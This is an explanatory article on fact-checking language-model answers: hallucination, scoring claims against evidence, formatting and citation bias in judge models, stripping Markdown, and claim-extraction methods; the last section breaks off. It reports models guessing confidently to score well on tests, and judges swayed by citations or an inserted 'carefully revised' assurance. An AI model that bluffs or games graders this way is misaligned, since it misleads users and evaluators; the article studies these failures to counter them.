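# Checking factual claims in language model output and separating evidence from stated confidence

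## The separate questions in checking an AI-written answer

Checking an AI-written answer means working out which of its statements are true, what evidence supports them, and whether the wording is more confident than that evidence justifies. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from large collections of text and produce new text in response to a request. One answer about a company's results may contain a bold headline, a table, half a dozen figures, an opinion about the management and a link to a news story. Readers tend to form a single impression of how good the whole answer is.

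### Why a false sentence reads as well as a true one

Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, fits the model to patterns in text. Spelling and grammar follow strong patterns, and models rarely get them wrong, but many facts follow no pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use birthdays as an example. Nothing about a person's name predicts their birthday, yet a model can always produce a well-formed date. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

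The same paper gives a rough lower bound on such errors. For facts with no pattern, a model that has only been pretrained should be wrong at least about as often as the share of those facts that occur exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays occur exactly once, at least about 20% of the model's answers about birthdays should be wrong. The facts seen only once are used to estimate how many the model never saw.

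Later training could teach a model to write "I don't know" instead. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for abstaining. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then scores 0.3 points on average, while abstaining scores zero. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. At a threshold of 90%, each error loses nine points, so the same guess loses six points on average. Answering then scores better on average than abstaining only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

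### What one overall rating hides

Models have become much more knowledgeable since then, but a model that knows more doesn't necessarily guess less. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures the two separately. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, answering 79% of questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so when it doesn't give the right answer, it almost always declines or answers in part. Fable 5.2 also leads on the test's net score, which rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones, with 67. If that score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its scale suggests, Fable 5.2 still answered about 12% of the questions wrong.

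A single answer can mix supported and unsupported claims, even within one sentence. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) split chatbot-written biographies into short statements, each containing one piece of information, and compared every statement with Wikipedia. Sentences from the ChatGPT of that time contained 4.4 such statements on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. A pass-or-fail grade for the whole answer hides how much of it is supported. In one of the paper's illustrations, Wikipedia supports two thirds of the statements in one biography and a tenth of those in another, but both score zero if every statement must be supported.

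An answer can also have faults other than factual errors. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the replies on five criteria, including factuality, timeliness and transparency about sources and uncertainty. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate, but several models presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout the country. Such an answer may be well sourced and correct for a reader in England but mislead a reader in Scotland.

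### Five questions

Suppose a chatbot writes, in bold type, that revenue at Harrow Mills (an invented company) "clearly rose 12% in 2025". Checking that sentence involves five questions, and each requires a different kind of work.

1. *How is it presented?* The bold type is formatting: layout and markup such as headings, lists, tables and emoji, as distinct from what the words assert. Most language models produce it in Markdown, a plain-text code in which, for example, pairs of asterisks make a word bold.
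2. *What does it assert?* Here, that revenue in 2025 was 12% higher than in 2024. This is a checkable claim, one that evidence could show to be true or false. "Harrow Mills is an inspiring company" is not.
3. *What supports it?* Evidence is material outside the claim, such as a document, a dataset or a calculation, that bears on whether the claim is true. Evidence supports a claim when it establishes it. An annual report with both years' revenue would do; an article that merely mentions Harrow Mills would not, even if the chatbot links to it.
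4. *Is it true?* That depends on what the company sold, whatever any document has to say about it.
5. *How certain does it sound?* "Clearly" is stated confidence, the certainty that an answer expresses through a number, a word such as "probably" or simply an assertive tone.

People easily confuse these questions, and the last is ambiguous even when the confidence is given as a number. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed eight chatbot users an answer with a label such as "85%". Some read it as the chance that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was accurate, and others as the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between these interpretations during one interview.

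### How the questions come apart

A claim can be true but unsupported. For example, a chatbot with no access to Harrow Mills' accounts might guess 12% and happen to be right. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) measured how often a model gave correct answers without support. Each prompt left out a necessary fact and came in two versions that looked identical to the model. The hidden fact made the same answer right in one version and wrong in the other. In 21 of 64 cases, the model gave a definite answer that the visible information did not support. Eleven of these answers were right by accident and ten were wrong. A control program then fetched the missing evidence whenever it detected an unsupported answer, without knowing which answers were wrong. Correct answers rose from 54 to all 64, and supported answers from 43 to 64. Checking only for accuracy would have missed the eleven lucky guesses.

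A claim can also be supported but false, as when the chatbot correctly repeats 12% from a newspaper that misprinted 2%. Min and colleagues found a real case in Wikipedia. The search-based chatbot PerplexityAI wrote that the film *Kick* had brought Sajid Nadiadwala various awards for debut directors, and a sentence in Wikipedia agreed, but a table there listed only one award. Partly for this reason, their method scores support from a named source and does not try to score truth directly. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) adds a second way for a supported claim to be false, in which the model misreads a correct source, but by the definition used here the source does not support that claim.

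Support from sources is still the best practical guide to whether a claim is true. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) checked chatbots' search-based answers claim by claim and found that claims with no support in the retrieved pages were less factual than supported claims.

In the third case, the wording is certain but the claim is unsupported. An example is "Harrow Mills will undoubtedly double its revenue by 2028," with no forecast or order book behind it. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training encourages this tone because the people who rate answers prefer assertive text to hedged text. The essay also separates tone from internal confidence, which is estimated from the model itself, for instance from the probabilities it assigns to its words. Those probabilities can be well calibrated, so that claims given 70% are true about 70% of the time, even when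 every sentence is worded as settled fact.

The last case is a claim that is hedged but well supported, such as "Revenue may possibly have risen by around 12%," written with the audited accounts at hand. This usually does less harm. People interviewed by Warren and colleagues found low confidence in a correct answer confusing but acceptable, while high confidence in a wrong answer would put them off using the system. Still, excessive hedging leads readers to check claims unnecessarily, and they learn to ignore hedges that reflect real doubt.

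### Retrieval, judge models and verdicts

Automated checking needs documents to check claims against, and finding them is called retrieval. The system may search the web or a fixed collection, such as a company's filings. Most current systems then use a judge model, which is a language model that assesses text, to decide whether a document supports a claim.

In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), for example, Claude Opus 4.7 split 26 answers into separate factual claims and listed the sources cited for each claim. GPT-5.4 then received one claim at a time with the cited passages and judged whether they supported it. Its instructions were to count a claim as fully supported only if the passages supported every part of it. The run cost about two dollars, while checking a single biography by hand had cost Min and colleagues four dollars.

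Each claim receives one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or insufficient evidence. The third is common. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) had people compare 320 claims with web search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted under 3% and were inconclusive for the remaining 42% or so. A system that treated every unsupported claim as false would have labeled well over a hundred inconclusive claims false.

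### Precision and recall

Two measures turn a list of verdicts into a score. Precision is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports:

precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer

If precision is the only measure, an answer can score 100% by making one safe claim. Recall measures how much of the required content an answer includes. It is harder to compute because somebody has to decide what a complete answer contains. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) describes the typical failure, in which an answer has good evidence for each item it names but leaves out some of the items the question asked for.

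Song and colleagues use a shortcut. They take the median number of claims that different models make in answers to the same kind of question, call it *K*, and define

recall = supported claims ÷ *K*, up to a maximum of 1

The combined score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either measure is low. If *K* = 16, recall is the number of supported claims divided by 16, up to a maximum of 1. An answer with four claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.25, and scores 0.40. A longer answer with 20 claims, 15 of them supported, has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.94, and scores 0.83, even though it contains five claims that a reader should not rely on. Recall also ignores how important each claim is, so an answer with 16 trivial supported claims gets full recall.

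### The manual practice behind the automated methods

These systems automate a method that professional fact checkers already used. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 fact checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites. The historians and students mostly stayed on the site they were judging, and official-looking logos and domain names often misled them. The fact checkers glanced at the site, then opened new browser tabs to see what other sources said about it, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. They reached better-founded conclusions in a fraction of the time.

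The technique needs some adjustment for AI text. The University of Maryland's *Assess Content* tells students that a chatbot's answer has no author whose credibility they could look up. The University of Nevada, Reno's library guide therefore replaces the question of who is behind the information with "who can verify this information?" For Harrow Mills' revenue, that would be the company's auditor or the regulator that holds its filings.

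The University of Geneva's *The art of using your (artificial) intelligence wisely* describes a procedure for checking an AI-written answer. The reader first breaks the answer into specific, searchable claims, then opens a new tab and looks for one of them in reliable sources, watching for correct details in a wrong context, such as a real author credited with an invented article. The reader then looks for assumptions, including those in their own request. For example, the question "Why did Harrow Mills' revenue fall?" assumes that it fell. Finally, the reader judges what is true, misleading or wrong, and repeats the process with the next claim.

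Few people check AI answers systematically. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Among the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they check AI output at least sometimes, but only 25% described comparing it with other sources. Another 11% said they check when something looks suspicious. That habit misses the errors that most need checking, because a fluent error doesn't look suspicious.

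### The order of steps

A full check follows a fixed order: removing the formatting, isolating the claims, finding evidence, judging each claim, and comparing those verdicts with the stated confidence.

The first step is to remove formatting, so that headings and bold type don't sway the person or judge model checking the answer. Isolating the claims involves decomposition, which splits a passage into claims that can stand alone, and decontextualization, which adds the names, dates and conditions a claim needs outside its passage. For example, "It rose 12%" becomes "Harrow Mills' revenue rose 12% from 2024 to 2025". Without those details, a search is unlikely to find the right document.

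Stated confidence is checked last because it has to be compared with the verdicts on the claims. The wording that expresses it is easily lost before then. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* instructed the first model to skip pure hedges, which is sensible when the only question is support but removes wording needed for the final comparison. The checker should therefore keep the original sentence next to each extracted claim. If the annual report shows a 12% rise, "clearly" was fair. If the only evidence is a preliminary estimate, the sentence is an overstated claim, worded with more certainty than its evidence warrants, even if the final accounts later confirm the figure.

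## How formatting influences judgment and how to remove it

Layout affects how people and judge models rate an answer, even when the content stays the same. The usual test is to show them two versions of one answer that differ only in layout and ask which is better. The right verdict is a tie, so a consistent preference for either version is a bias.

### How judge models respond to Markdown

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran this test on five judge models in use in 2025. There were 50 questions, ten each on mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, following instructions and creative writing. For every question, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the same content once in Markdown and once in plain prose. Each judge saw both versions and answered A, B or tie. Soumik then repeated every comparison in reverse order and averaged the results, so that a habit of picking the first answer could not pass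 for a preference about layout. The score is

style bias = share of verdicts for Markdown − share of verdicts for prose

The score runs from −1 for a judge that always chooses prose to +1 for one that always chooses Markdown. A judge that never declared a tie and chose Markdown 88% of the time would score 0.88 − 0.12 = +0.76.

| Judge model | Style bias, all topics | Mathematics | Creative writing | Chose Markdown in a 30-pair sample |
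|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 | 53% |

The order of the answers mattered far less. When both answers were identical, no judge's preference for one position exceeded 0.04 on the same kind of scale.

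To see whether people share the preference for Markdown, Soumik and one volunteer each judged the 30 pairs in the table's last column. They chose Markdown 57% of the time and agreed on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance. This evidence is weak because there were only two judges, one of them had designed the experiment, and the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. The sample also seems to exaggerate Llama's bias. Llama chose Markdown in 73% of these pairs and prose in 3%, which gives a score of +0.70, compared with +0.40 for the full set. Even so, chance can hardly explain the gap between their 57% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97%.

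Newer judges may be less sensitive to surface features. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon mark identical documents under different filenames. The effects were small and uneven. For example, a document labeled with the name Chen scored about 0.05 lower than the same document labeled Sergey. This is only weak evidence, because the test didn't vary the formatting.

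Formatting can also lead a judge to choose the worse answer. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) used pairs with one better and one worse answer, kept the better one concise, and made the worse one longer, either in plain text or in Markdown. The judge's accuracy generally fell, most sharply on general chat and safety questions. Because the Markdown answers were also longer, formatting may not account for all of the drop.

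### Why one bias figure is not enough

The size of the bias depends on the text as well as the judge. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) showed judges the same correct answer twice, once plain and once with a single bullet marker in front, and asked which was more faithful to the source text. For answers of one or two words, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the bulleted version 24% of the time in English and 43% in Turkish. For Turkish answers of 16 words or more, it chose the bulleted version 81% of the time. GLM-5.2 chose it less often as answers got longer, dropping from about 90% to 65%. Gemini 3.5 Flash almost never chose it at any length.

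Ballı noticed this because a software fault had applied the length limit for the judges' one-letter verdicts to the model writing the Turkish answers, cutting them to about two words. Anyone using those results to correct for style would have got the size of the bias wrong for longer answers and, with DeepSeek, its direction too. The test also always showed the two versions in the same order, so some of the apparent bias against bullets could be a preference for one position.

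Citations present a more serious problem for fact-checking, because they look like evidence. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, added source titles, citation markers and evidence blocks to answers to factual questions without changing the substance. GPT-5.5 preferred the version with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Even the lower two figures indicate bias, because the judges could declare a tie and an unbiased judge would have preferred the cited version close to 0% of the time. Extra length didn't explain the effect. Source labels had the most influence, and the judges often justified their choice by calling the cited answer better supported or easier to verify.

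Most of these experiments measure which answer a judge prefers. Deciding whether an annual report supports one sentence is a narrower task, and layout is less able to influence it. A style bias of +0.76 therefore doesn't mean that 76% of support verdicts would be wrong, but it does mean that a judge shouldn't see layout that is irrelevant to the question.

### What people vote for

The evidence on people is larger but less direct. Compar:IA is a French government website where a user enters a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed 137,113 of these votes, covering 116 models. They used the Bradley–Terry model, which turns wins and losses into ratings much as chess ratings do, and added the formatting of the two answers:

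P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …)

Here β_A and β_B represent how strongly voters favor each model. Each Δ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as the amount of bold text, and each γ is that feature's weight, estimated from the votes. The function σ turns the total into a probability.

When bold was the only feature in the calculation, answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 27% higher odds of winning. Including headings, lists, emoji and code blocks lowered the figure to 19%, equivalent to raising the chance of winning between two evenly matched models from 50% to about 54%. The figure for headings dropped from 22% to 9% and the figure for lists from 17% to 7%. Answers that use one kind of formatting tend to use the others, so the figure for a feature tested alone includes the effects of the rest. Longer answers also contain more formatting.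 After Zilinskas and colleagues accounted for length and vocabulary too, the figure for bold fell to 11%, and the effect of lists was too small to distinguish from zero.

Correcting for formatting changes some models' ratings considerably. Mistral Large 2512, which uses heavy formatting, fell from 3rd place to 24th, while the more concise GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. Adding length and language to the correction moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

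It is less clear whether the raw or corrected ranking is more accurate. Bold text may sway voters regardless of content, or better models may use more of it because they organize their answers more clearly, in which case the correction removes a sign of real quality. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven tests of capability that don't depend on votes. The correlation with the broadest test, the Epoch Capabilities Index, was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after correcting for formatting and 0.64 after the full correction. These figures are too uncertain to show that correcting for formatting made the ranking worse, but nothing suggests that it helped. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and corrected rankings side by side.

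Bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning the vote when the user voted after one request, and 7% higher odds when the user voted after several. People who continue a conversation may read more carefully, but they may also have different questions or goals, and we can't tell from the votes which of these explains the difference.

### Conversational tone and the decision to check

Tone has a similar effect, and removing the Markdown doesn't change the tone. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, recruited 477 people for an online experiment in which a health chatbot gave false information, including the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Some participants received a more conversational version of the chatbot than others. Each participant also had one of four verification options: none, an icon warning that the information might be wrong, a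 button they had to click before continuing, or a button they could ignore.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), Penn State's account of a study, reports that participants found false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. The researchers attribute this to the conversational style suppressing the belief that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgment. A warning icon alone was not enough to lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked to verify the information. Nearly half of the participants did so when they had the option. They may have been more skeptical to begin with, so the drop in their trust may overstate what the button would do for everyone else.

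Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found a similar pattern in information search, where people agreed more with wrong answers when the chatbot was warmer. Whether people checked the answers depended largely on the person. Some always did and others never did, even when fact-checking tools were available.

Friendly phrases such as "Great question!" contain no factual claims about the subject, so the checker removes them when isolating the claims. The checker must keep words that express certainty in order to compare them with the evidence later.

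### What deleting the symbols loses

The simplest way to remove Markdown is to delete its symbols. The following invented passage about Harrow Mills shows why that fails.

```
### Harrow Mills (£ million)

| Segment     | Revenue in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|-------------|-----------------|------------------|
| Flour       | 38              | 27%              |
| Animal feed | 18              | -10%             |

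**Not yet completed:**
- repayment of the 2023 loan
- the sale of the old mill
```

A program that deletes every hash, vertical bar, asterisk and hyphen leaves this:

```
Harrow Mills (£ million)
Segment Revenue in 2025 Change from 2024
Flour 38 27%
Animal feed 18 10%
Not yet completed:
repayment of the 2023 loan
the sale of the old mill
```

The hyphen in "-10%" was a minus sign, so removing it makes a fall in revenue look like a rise. "Animal feed 18 10%" has no company, year or unit, and it doesn't show which number is the revenue. Once a program splits the text line by line, the last two lines are misleading, because "repayment of the 2023 loan" on its own suggests that the company has repaid it.

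A careful conversion produces four sentences:

1. Harrow Mills' animal feed segment had revenue of £18 million in 2025, down 10% from 2024.
2. Harrow Mills' flour segment had revenue of £38 million in 2025, up 27% from 2024.
3. Harrow Mills has not yet completed repayment of the 2023 loan.
4. Harrow Mills has not yet completed the sale of the old mill.

The conversion leaves out the two segments' combined revenue of £56 million. The sum is correct, but the passage never stated it, and a checker should judge only what the answer asserts.

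### The removal procedure, element by element

The general rule is to put into words whatever a mark conveys and then remove the mark. A program that does this has to parse the Markdown's structure so that it can tell a minus sign from a bullet.

Bold and emoji can usually be deleted without replacement, since bold text in a paragraph adds emphasis and most emoji are decoration. The exceptions are marks that carry information. A tick or cross in a table cell means yes or no, and an arrow may be the only sign that a figure fell. Bold sometimes has a stated meaning too. Zilinskas and colleagues use it for the highest correlation in each row when they compare rankings. The converted sentence needs to replace such marks with words like "yes", "fell" or "highest".

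A heading often supplies the subject, year or unit for everything beneath it. In the example, only the heading names Harrow Mills and says that the figures are in millions of pounds. *Document Retrieval-Aware Chunking (D-RAC)* (Allu, Sivaprakash and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prepares company documents for searching and attaches to each passage the full chain of headings above it, such as "Plan Overview > Eligibility > Age Limits". The same method works for an AI-written answer, where a figure may depend on a heading two levels up.

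A heading such as "Revenue surged in 2025" is also a claim, and the checker should keep it as a sentence. Other headings name content that the section doesn't contain. *DailyReport* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI systems that search the web and write reports, tells its judge model not to give credit for a section title unless the text below it contains the required information.

**Lists.** A list item usually completes a sentence that began above the list, so the converter repeats that lead-in for each item. This works when the lead-in applies to every item separately, as "Not yet completed" does, but not when the items are alternatives. If an answer says that Harrow Mills will close one of the following sites and then lists three, repeating the lead-in would turn one predicted closure into three, so the converter has to write the list as a single sentence with "or". When the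 order of a list is part of the content, as in a recipe or a list of the largest customers, the converted sentences should say "first" or "second-largest".

A table cell can't be interpreted without its row and column labels. Allu and colleagues turn every row into one self-contained sentence and forbid merging rows. In their example, a 16-year insurance policy requires 8 years of payments and provides 25 years of income, while a 20-year policy requires 10 years of payments and provides 30 years of income. Merging these rows into "policies last 16 or 20 years, with payments for 8 or 10 years" could lead a reader to conclude that a 16-year policy with 10 years of payments exists.

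In a test with 762 questions, their system had a recall of 0.80 in its first six results, compared with 0.72 for plain text extraction. The two systems also read and divided the documents differently, so the result doesn't show how much the table rule contributed.

Han and colleagues go further and treat each cell as a separate claim, with its row and column labels added. The two approaches can be combined. Each of the first two Harrow Mills sentences keeps one table row intact, and decomposition can then separate the revenue figure from the percentage change. When a fact appears in both a table and the text, Han and colleagues also keep both versions, which is sensible because the two may disagree.

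The converter should remove each link from the text and separately store the address, the linked words, and the sentence the link belonged to. The judge then can't give credit just because a citation is present, and the stored details can be used to check the source later. Words such as "according to the company's annual report" should stay in the sentence, because they are a claim about where the information came from.

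**Quotations, deletions and notes.** A block quotation shows that the words belong to someone else, so the converted text should say who said them. Struck-through text shows a correction. Deleting only the symbols from `~~12%~~ 2%` leaves "12% 2%", which hides that the writer withdrew the first figure. If an asterisk after a number leads to a note such as "excludes the mill sold in March", that condition belongs in the same sentence as the number. Code in a code block should stay exactly as written.

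Allu and colleagues leave out images and charts to avoid invented descriptions in their search index. A fact checker can't simply do the same, because a chart may contain claims that appear nowhere else. If it can't read a chart reliably, it should list the chart as unchecked.

Some answers end with an assurance that the writer has verified everything. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added a statement that the answer had been carefully revised, without changing the answer itself. One small judge model, Llama-3.1-8B, then scored the answers 0.4 to 1.2 points higher on average on a ten-point scale, depending on the set of questions. The copy of the answer given to the judge should omit such remarks. If the writer claims to have taken figures from the audited accounts, the checker should store that claim and test it.

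### Checking the conversion

A program can remove bold type reliably, but turning an irregular table into sentences often takes a language model, which can introduce errors. A program can easily catch some of these by checking that the original and the converted text contain the same numbers, and that no minus signs or words such as "not" and "except" have been lost. These checks won't detect two figures that have swapped rows, so a person should also read a sample.

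Because of the software fault described earlier, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 generated items in full before calculating any statistics. If 30% of the items are faulty, a sample of 13 has a 99% chance of including at least one, since 1 − 0.7¹³ ≈ 0.99. If only 1% are faulty, a sample of 15 has just a 14% chance. Reading a sample is therefore likely to catch a broken converter but will probably miss an occasional error, so the checker should compare any important figure with the original table.

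### Alternatives to removal

The easiest alternative is to leave the formatting in place and ask the judge to ignore it. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), human raters saw the raw Markdown symbols and had instructions not to let them influence the assessment. Soumik suggests the same for judge models, as one of two options. A related technique, asking the judge to reason step by step before giving its verdict, reduced style bias from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4, though the remaining bias is still large in both.

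Stricter instructions can remove the bias toward citations, but they can also make judges overlook real differences in reasoning. Zhao and colleagues tested five levels of instruction, from a plain request for a preference to a strict rule that required ties. In 100 of the test pairs, both answers reached the same correct conclusion, but only the plain answer gave the complete reasoning. The cited answer omitted or weakened a necessary step. Two people independently preferred the plain answer in 91 of these pairs. As the instructions became stricter, the judges stopped rewarding citations but increasingly called these pairs ties. They still recognized clearly wrong answers at least 93% of the time, so a test that used only right and wrong answers would not have revealed this problem.

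A better way to compare two answers is to first rewrite both in the same format. Zhao and colleagues did this in two steps. A first model call removed the citation display and recorded what remained, including the conclusion, the completeness of the reasoning and any unsupported claims. A second call compared the two records without seeing the originals. The judges then picked the better plain answer in 96.5% to 100% of cases, but each comparison required a second call. The first call must not improve what it rewrites, because if the model fills in a missing step, the comparison will not reveal the gap.

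Statistical correction, as in the Compar:IA analysis, can estimate how a ranking of models would change if they all formatted their answers alike. It doesn't require rewriting the answers, but it needs thousands of judgments and can't establish whether any one of them is correct. For example, an estimate that bold text raises the odds of a vote by 19% doesn't help a reader check whether Harrow Mills' revenue rose by 12%.

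Removing the formatting is the most suitable of these methods for checking the claims in one answer. It requires no second answer or large set of votes, and a person can compare the result with the original line by line.

### Formatting for the reader

Formatting also helps readers, so part of the measured bias toward it is probably good judgment. A table of twelve figures is easier to scan than twelve sentences, and numbered steps are easier to follow while working. Soumik found the strongest preference for Markdown in technical subjects, where headings, lists and code blocks are most useful, and grants that the judges may be responding to a real advantage there.

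That is a reason to keep two copies of the answer, a plain one for the person or judge model doing the checking and a formatted one for readers. Each sentence in the plain copy should include a reference to the cell, list item or paragraph it came from, so that verdicts can be matched to the right place in the formatted answer.

Evaluators can assess presentation on its own. If the user asked for a table, the answer should contain one. Han and colleagues count format requirements as part of following instructions, which they score separately from factual accuracy. Visible citations also help readers look up sources, even though the judge's copy leaves them out.

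If the check finds a wrong figure, it should be corrected in the formatted copy too, because that is the copy the reader sees. Bold type should be removed from any unsupported claim, because it draws attention to the claim. In the Harrow Mills example, the reader would still see the original table, so if the accounts showed that animal feed revenue fell by 4%, the checker would change "-10%" to "-4%" in that table.

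## Isolating the claims that can be checked

A statement that evidence could settle is checkable in practice only if it is specific enough for a fact-checker to know what evidence to look for. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, gave this rule to people labeling sentences in chatbot answers. The labelers also had to ignore whether a sentence had a citation, whether it answered the user's question, and whether it was true, since false claims are just as checkable as true ones.

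### Applying the definition

Opinions fail the test because no evidence would settle them. "Harrow Mills is well run" is an opinion, and "Investors should sell their Harrow Mills shares" is advice. But the reasons given for them are often checkable. If the answer recommends selling "because debt doubled in 2025", the extractor (the person or program picking out the claims) should keep the claim about debt and mark the recommendation as an opinion, so the reader can see why it has no verdict. A claim that someone expressed an opinion is also checkable. For example, a transcript could settle whether the chief executive called the dividend too low.

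Forecasts are harder to classify. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's extraction method, discards speculation, such as a remark that a medical advance could revolutionize transplantation. That is reasonable for encyclopedic answers but could remove half the content of a financial note. The extractor should keep "Harrow Mills' revenue will rise 8% in 2026", along with its date, and mark it as a forecast, because the 2026 accounts will show whether it was right. Until the accounts appear, the verdict is insufficient evidence. A checker can verify "Harrow Mills expects revenue to rise 8% in 2026" today by looking up what the company has said. "Revenue could rise in 2026" can never be checked, because no result would contradict it.

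A causal statement such as "Revenue rose because wheat prices rose" contains two claims about events and a third claim that one caused the other. Evidence for both increases doesn't establish the causal link, so the extractor should keep the link as a separate claim. It should also preserve any attribution, since "management attributes the rise to wheat prices" is much easier to check than the causal statement itself.

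A claim with a vague quantity can usually be checked in part. "Revenue rose sharply" is false if revenue fell, but no figure marks the point where a rise becomes sharp. The extractor should keep the word "sharply" and not replace it with a number. Some statements look specific but don't identify their subject. Song and colleagues extracted a claim that a systematic review of sex differences in the effects of nicotine appeared in a named journal in 2019. Their annotators couldn't verify it because they couldn't tell which review it referred to.

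Many sentences mix fact with comment. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a partnership between two companies "illustrates the power of innovation". Only the partnership's existence can be checked. In another, an explosion spins a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, and Claimify keeps the number and drops the adjective. Sometimes it is unclear who made the comment. Suppose a sentence reports that John spoke of the help executives had given him, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". Either John talked about mentorship, which is a claim about what he said, or the writer added that interpretation.

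### Checkable and worth checking

A claim can be checkable without being worth checking, as with "3.2 is a number". Many earlier systems looked for "check-worthy" claims, using criteria such as public interest or potential harm. Metropolitansky and Larson regard check-worthiness as subjective and leave it out of their definition. The two ideas are easy to confuse. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a test set for automatic fact-checkers, describes its task as judging whether a claim is checkworthy, but its labels are "factual claim", "opinion", "not-a-claim" and "other", which classify statements by kind rather than importance.

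Which claims matter depends on the reader. A bank considering a loan to Harrow Mills needs to know whether the company repaid its last one, while a historian may care more about the year it was founded. It is therefore safer to extract every checkable claim before deciding which to check. Song and colleagues found that SAFE, an earlier system that filtered claims by relevance during extraction, unexpectedly removed verifiable claims. A reader who sees only the remaining claims can't tell that any are missing.

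### Why splitting has no natural end

A sentence that is half right needs to be split into separate claims, but it is less obvious where to stop. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which splits into one claim about each state. Those claims can be split further, into the claims that at least one state has banned plastic bags, that California has a ban of some kind, and even that California exists. Because the idea of a single fact doesn't determine where to stop, they don't use atomicity, the degree to which claims are indivisible, as a measure of quality.

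Splitting text into too many claims raises its factuality score, because the extra claims are nearly always true. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split one remark about Longwood House, Napoleon's home on Saint Helena, into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If only the last were false, the remark would still score 75%.

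Splitting text into smaller claims also takes more work, since every claim needs its own search and judgment. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of splitting the same texts. The instructions from FActScore, the 2023 method for checking biographies, produced an average of 22.9 claims per text, while Song and colleagues' VeriScore produced 8.3. The final verdicts were also less accurate with FActScore's smaller claims, scoring 65.5 compared with 69.8 for VeriScore on macro-F1, a 100-point measure that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported texts.

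### From FActScore to VeriScore

FActScore's method of splitting text into claims worked fairly well for biographies, which consist mostly of facts about one person. But it left pronouns in place, producing claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game", and it extracted every claim, whether or not it could be checked.

SAFE (2024) kept FActScore's splitting instructions but added steps to replace vague references and to judge relevance. These steps made it slow. Song and colleagues report that processing 100 claims one after another took 35 minutes with GPT-4. SAFE still extracted statements like "I am 1000% better".

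VeriScore (2024) extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, including the details of time, place and identity needed to specify it. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" therefore remains one claim. The model's input includes the user's question, up to three sentences before the target sentence and one after it, so it can replace pronouns as it extracts claims. Three people compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments.

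The number of claims VeriScore extracts varies sensibly with the type of text. It found about two per sentence in biographies and 0.03 per sentence in short stories.

### How Claimify works

Claimify (2025) separates decisions that VeriScore makes in one step. It takes a question and its answer, and processes the answer in four stages.

1. *Sentence splitting and context.* A program divides the answer into sentences and attaches the surrounding text to each. In the published test, every stage received the five preceding sentences, and the selection stage also received the five following ones. The context can include the headings above a sentence.
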